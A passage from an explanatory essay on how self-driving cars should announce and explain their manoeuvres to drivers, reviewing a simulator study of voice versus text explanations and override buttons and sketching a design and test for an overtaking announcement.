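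The model is more useful as a checklist than as a series of levels to work through from the bottom. A driver who can see that the car is indicating hardly needs level 1, whereas "Back in lane 1 km before exit" might be enough for her. The model also doesn't cover what she can do in response, so the designer has to add that.

### Voice, text and two buttons

Spoken explanations let a driver keep her eyes on the road, but they take time to hear and don't remain available afterwards. Text stays on the screen, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres during a one-second glance at it. *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared the two with 36 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a fully self-driving car. Everyone took three drives in the same order, first with no explanations or controls, then with two buttons, and finally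 with the buttons and explanations such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead". Half of the participants heard the explanations and half read them.

People trusted the car slightly more with voice than with text, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and pressed the buttons about one more time during the drive. Neither difference was reliable. With 18 people in each group, the true difference in trust could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 points in favour of text to 0.88 in favour of voice, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

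Participants could press "Inform" to ask the car to be more careful, which slowed it down for a few seconds, or "Intervene" to override it, which stopped the car if it was moving and made it carry on if it was stopping. The 17 people who spoke well of the buttons trusted the car more than the other 19 did (5.03 against 4.35). Avgousti takes this as a sign that optional controls build trust, but everybody had the buttons when they rated their trust, so people who already trusted the car may simply have liked its buttons more. The drive with both buttons and explanations was ranked most comfortable by 32 of the 36 participants, but it always came last, when they had had the most practice. A third of the participants found the buttons alone less comfortable than having neither buttons nor explanations, perhaps because a control is a burden to someone who doesn't know what the car is about to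 do.

Avgousti measured trust and button presses, but not sense of control. He also treated fewer presses as a good sign, assuming that the car was right. If the car may be wrong, fewer presses could equally mean that the operator is missing its mistakes.

The "Intervene" button needs a message because its effect depends on what the car is already doing. A driver who sees an obstacle and presses it will stop the car if it hasn't reacted yet, but will send it onwards if it has already begun braking. The simulator dealt with this by showing labels such as "Stop" and "Don't stop" for the buttons. Separate buttons for the two commands would be safer, because a driver in a hurry would never have to read a label to know what a press will do.

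### Adapting the message

A message that suits a new driver on an empty road may annoy an experienced driver or overload a busy one. *Explainability in Automated Driving* proposes that language models should word explanations to fit the driver's expertise and the urgency of the situation. The proposal draws on observations in instrumented vehicles and interviews after drives, but it is a design framework, and it remains to be seen whether drivers would control such a car better.

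Adapting explanations has risks. If a car drops messages when it judges that the driver is busy, she can no longer tell whether silence means that nothing is about to happen. Changing wording also takes longer to recognise than a fixed phrase, and a language model might add a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. It seems safer to adapt the detail and keep the core constant. An experienced driver can do without the reason for a routine manoeuvre, but she still needs the announcement and needs to know when the usual way of refusing won't work.

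### A design for one decision

The driver behind the lorry, from the earlier example, is in a car heading for the airport at 85 km/h. She has just decided to leave at the next exit for fuel but hasn't told the car. The times and targets below are illustrative.

| Element | Design |
|---|---|
| Decision | Let the car overtake the lorry, or stay behind it |
| Time available | 8 seconds from the announcement until the car starts to pull out |
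| Message | Voice: "Overtaking lorry. Brake to stay." Display: "Passing next exit. Airport by 17:40." |
| Available response | Touch the brake to cancel, or press "Take next exit" to change the goal |
| Test of success | She stops the manoeuvres she has reason to reject, lets the others go ahead, and feels less in control when she can't cancel |

The spoken announcement takes two seconds. If she needs another second to glance at the display, two to decide and half a second to brake, she has two and a half seconds to spare, which a slower or busier driver will need. Twenty seconds' notice would be more comfortable, but more of the announcements would turn out false, because the traffic could change in that time and the car might have to drop the plan.

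The car's planner stores the manoeuvre it has chosen, and that stored value triggers both the announcement and the eight-second countdown. If the announcement fails to play, the car stays in its lane. If a motorcycle appears and the planner cancels the manoeuvre, the voice says "Staying behind lorry".

Braking cancels the manoeuvre any time before the car pulls out, and the display confirms this with "Overtaking cancelled". If the driver braked only because the lorry slowed down, she can ask the car to try again. Once the car is crossing the line, "Brake to stay" no longer applies, and the display must show that. The exit button changes the car's goal, so she won't have to stop it from overtaking the next lorry as well.

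Researchers could test the design in a simulator where the car announces 40 manoeuvres to each driver. The driver would have a good reason to reject 20 of them, such as needing an exit or seeing a motorcycle the car has missed. A reasonable target would be for drivers to cancel at least 18 of those 20 and no more than 2 of the others, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. If the same drivers don't do clearly worse with a working brake and no message, the message is adding nothing. Drivers would rate their control before seeing how each manoeuvre ended. In a few extra trials, the car would announce that it couldn't cancel the manoeuvre, and ratings should be lower in those trials.

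The researchers would also compare every announcement with what the car then did. If drivers correctly choose which manoeuvres to reject but brake too late, the car should make its announcements earlier. If they brake in time but reject the wrong manoeuvres, the wording needs work.
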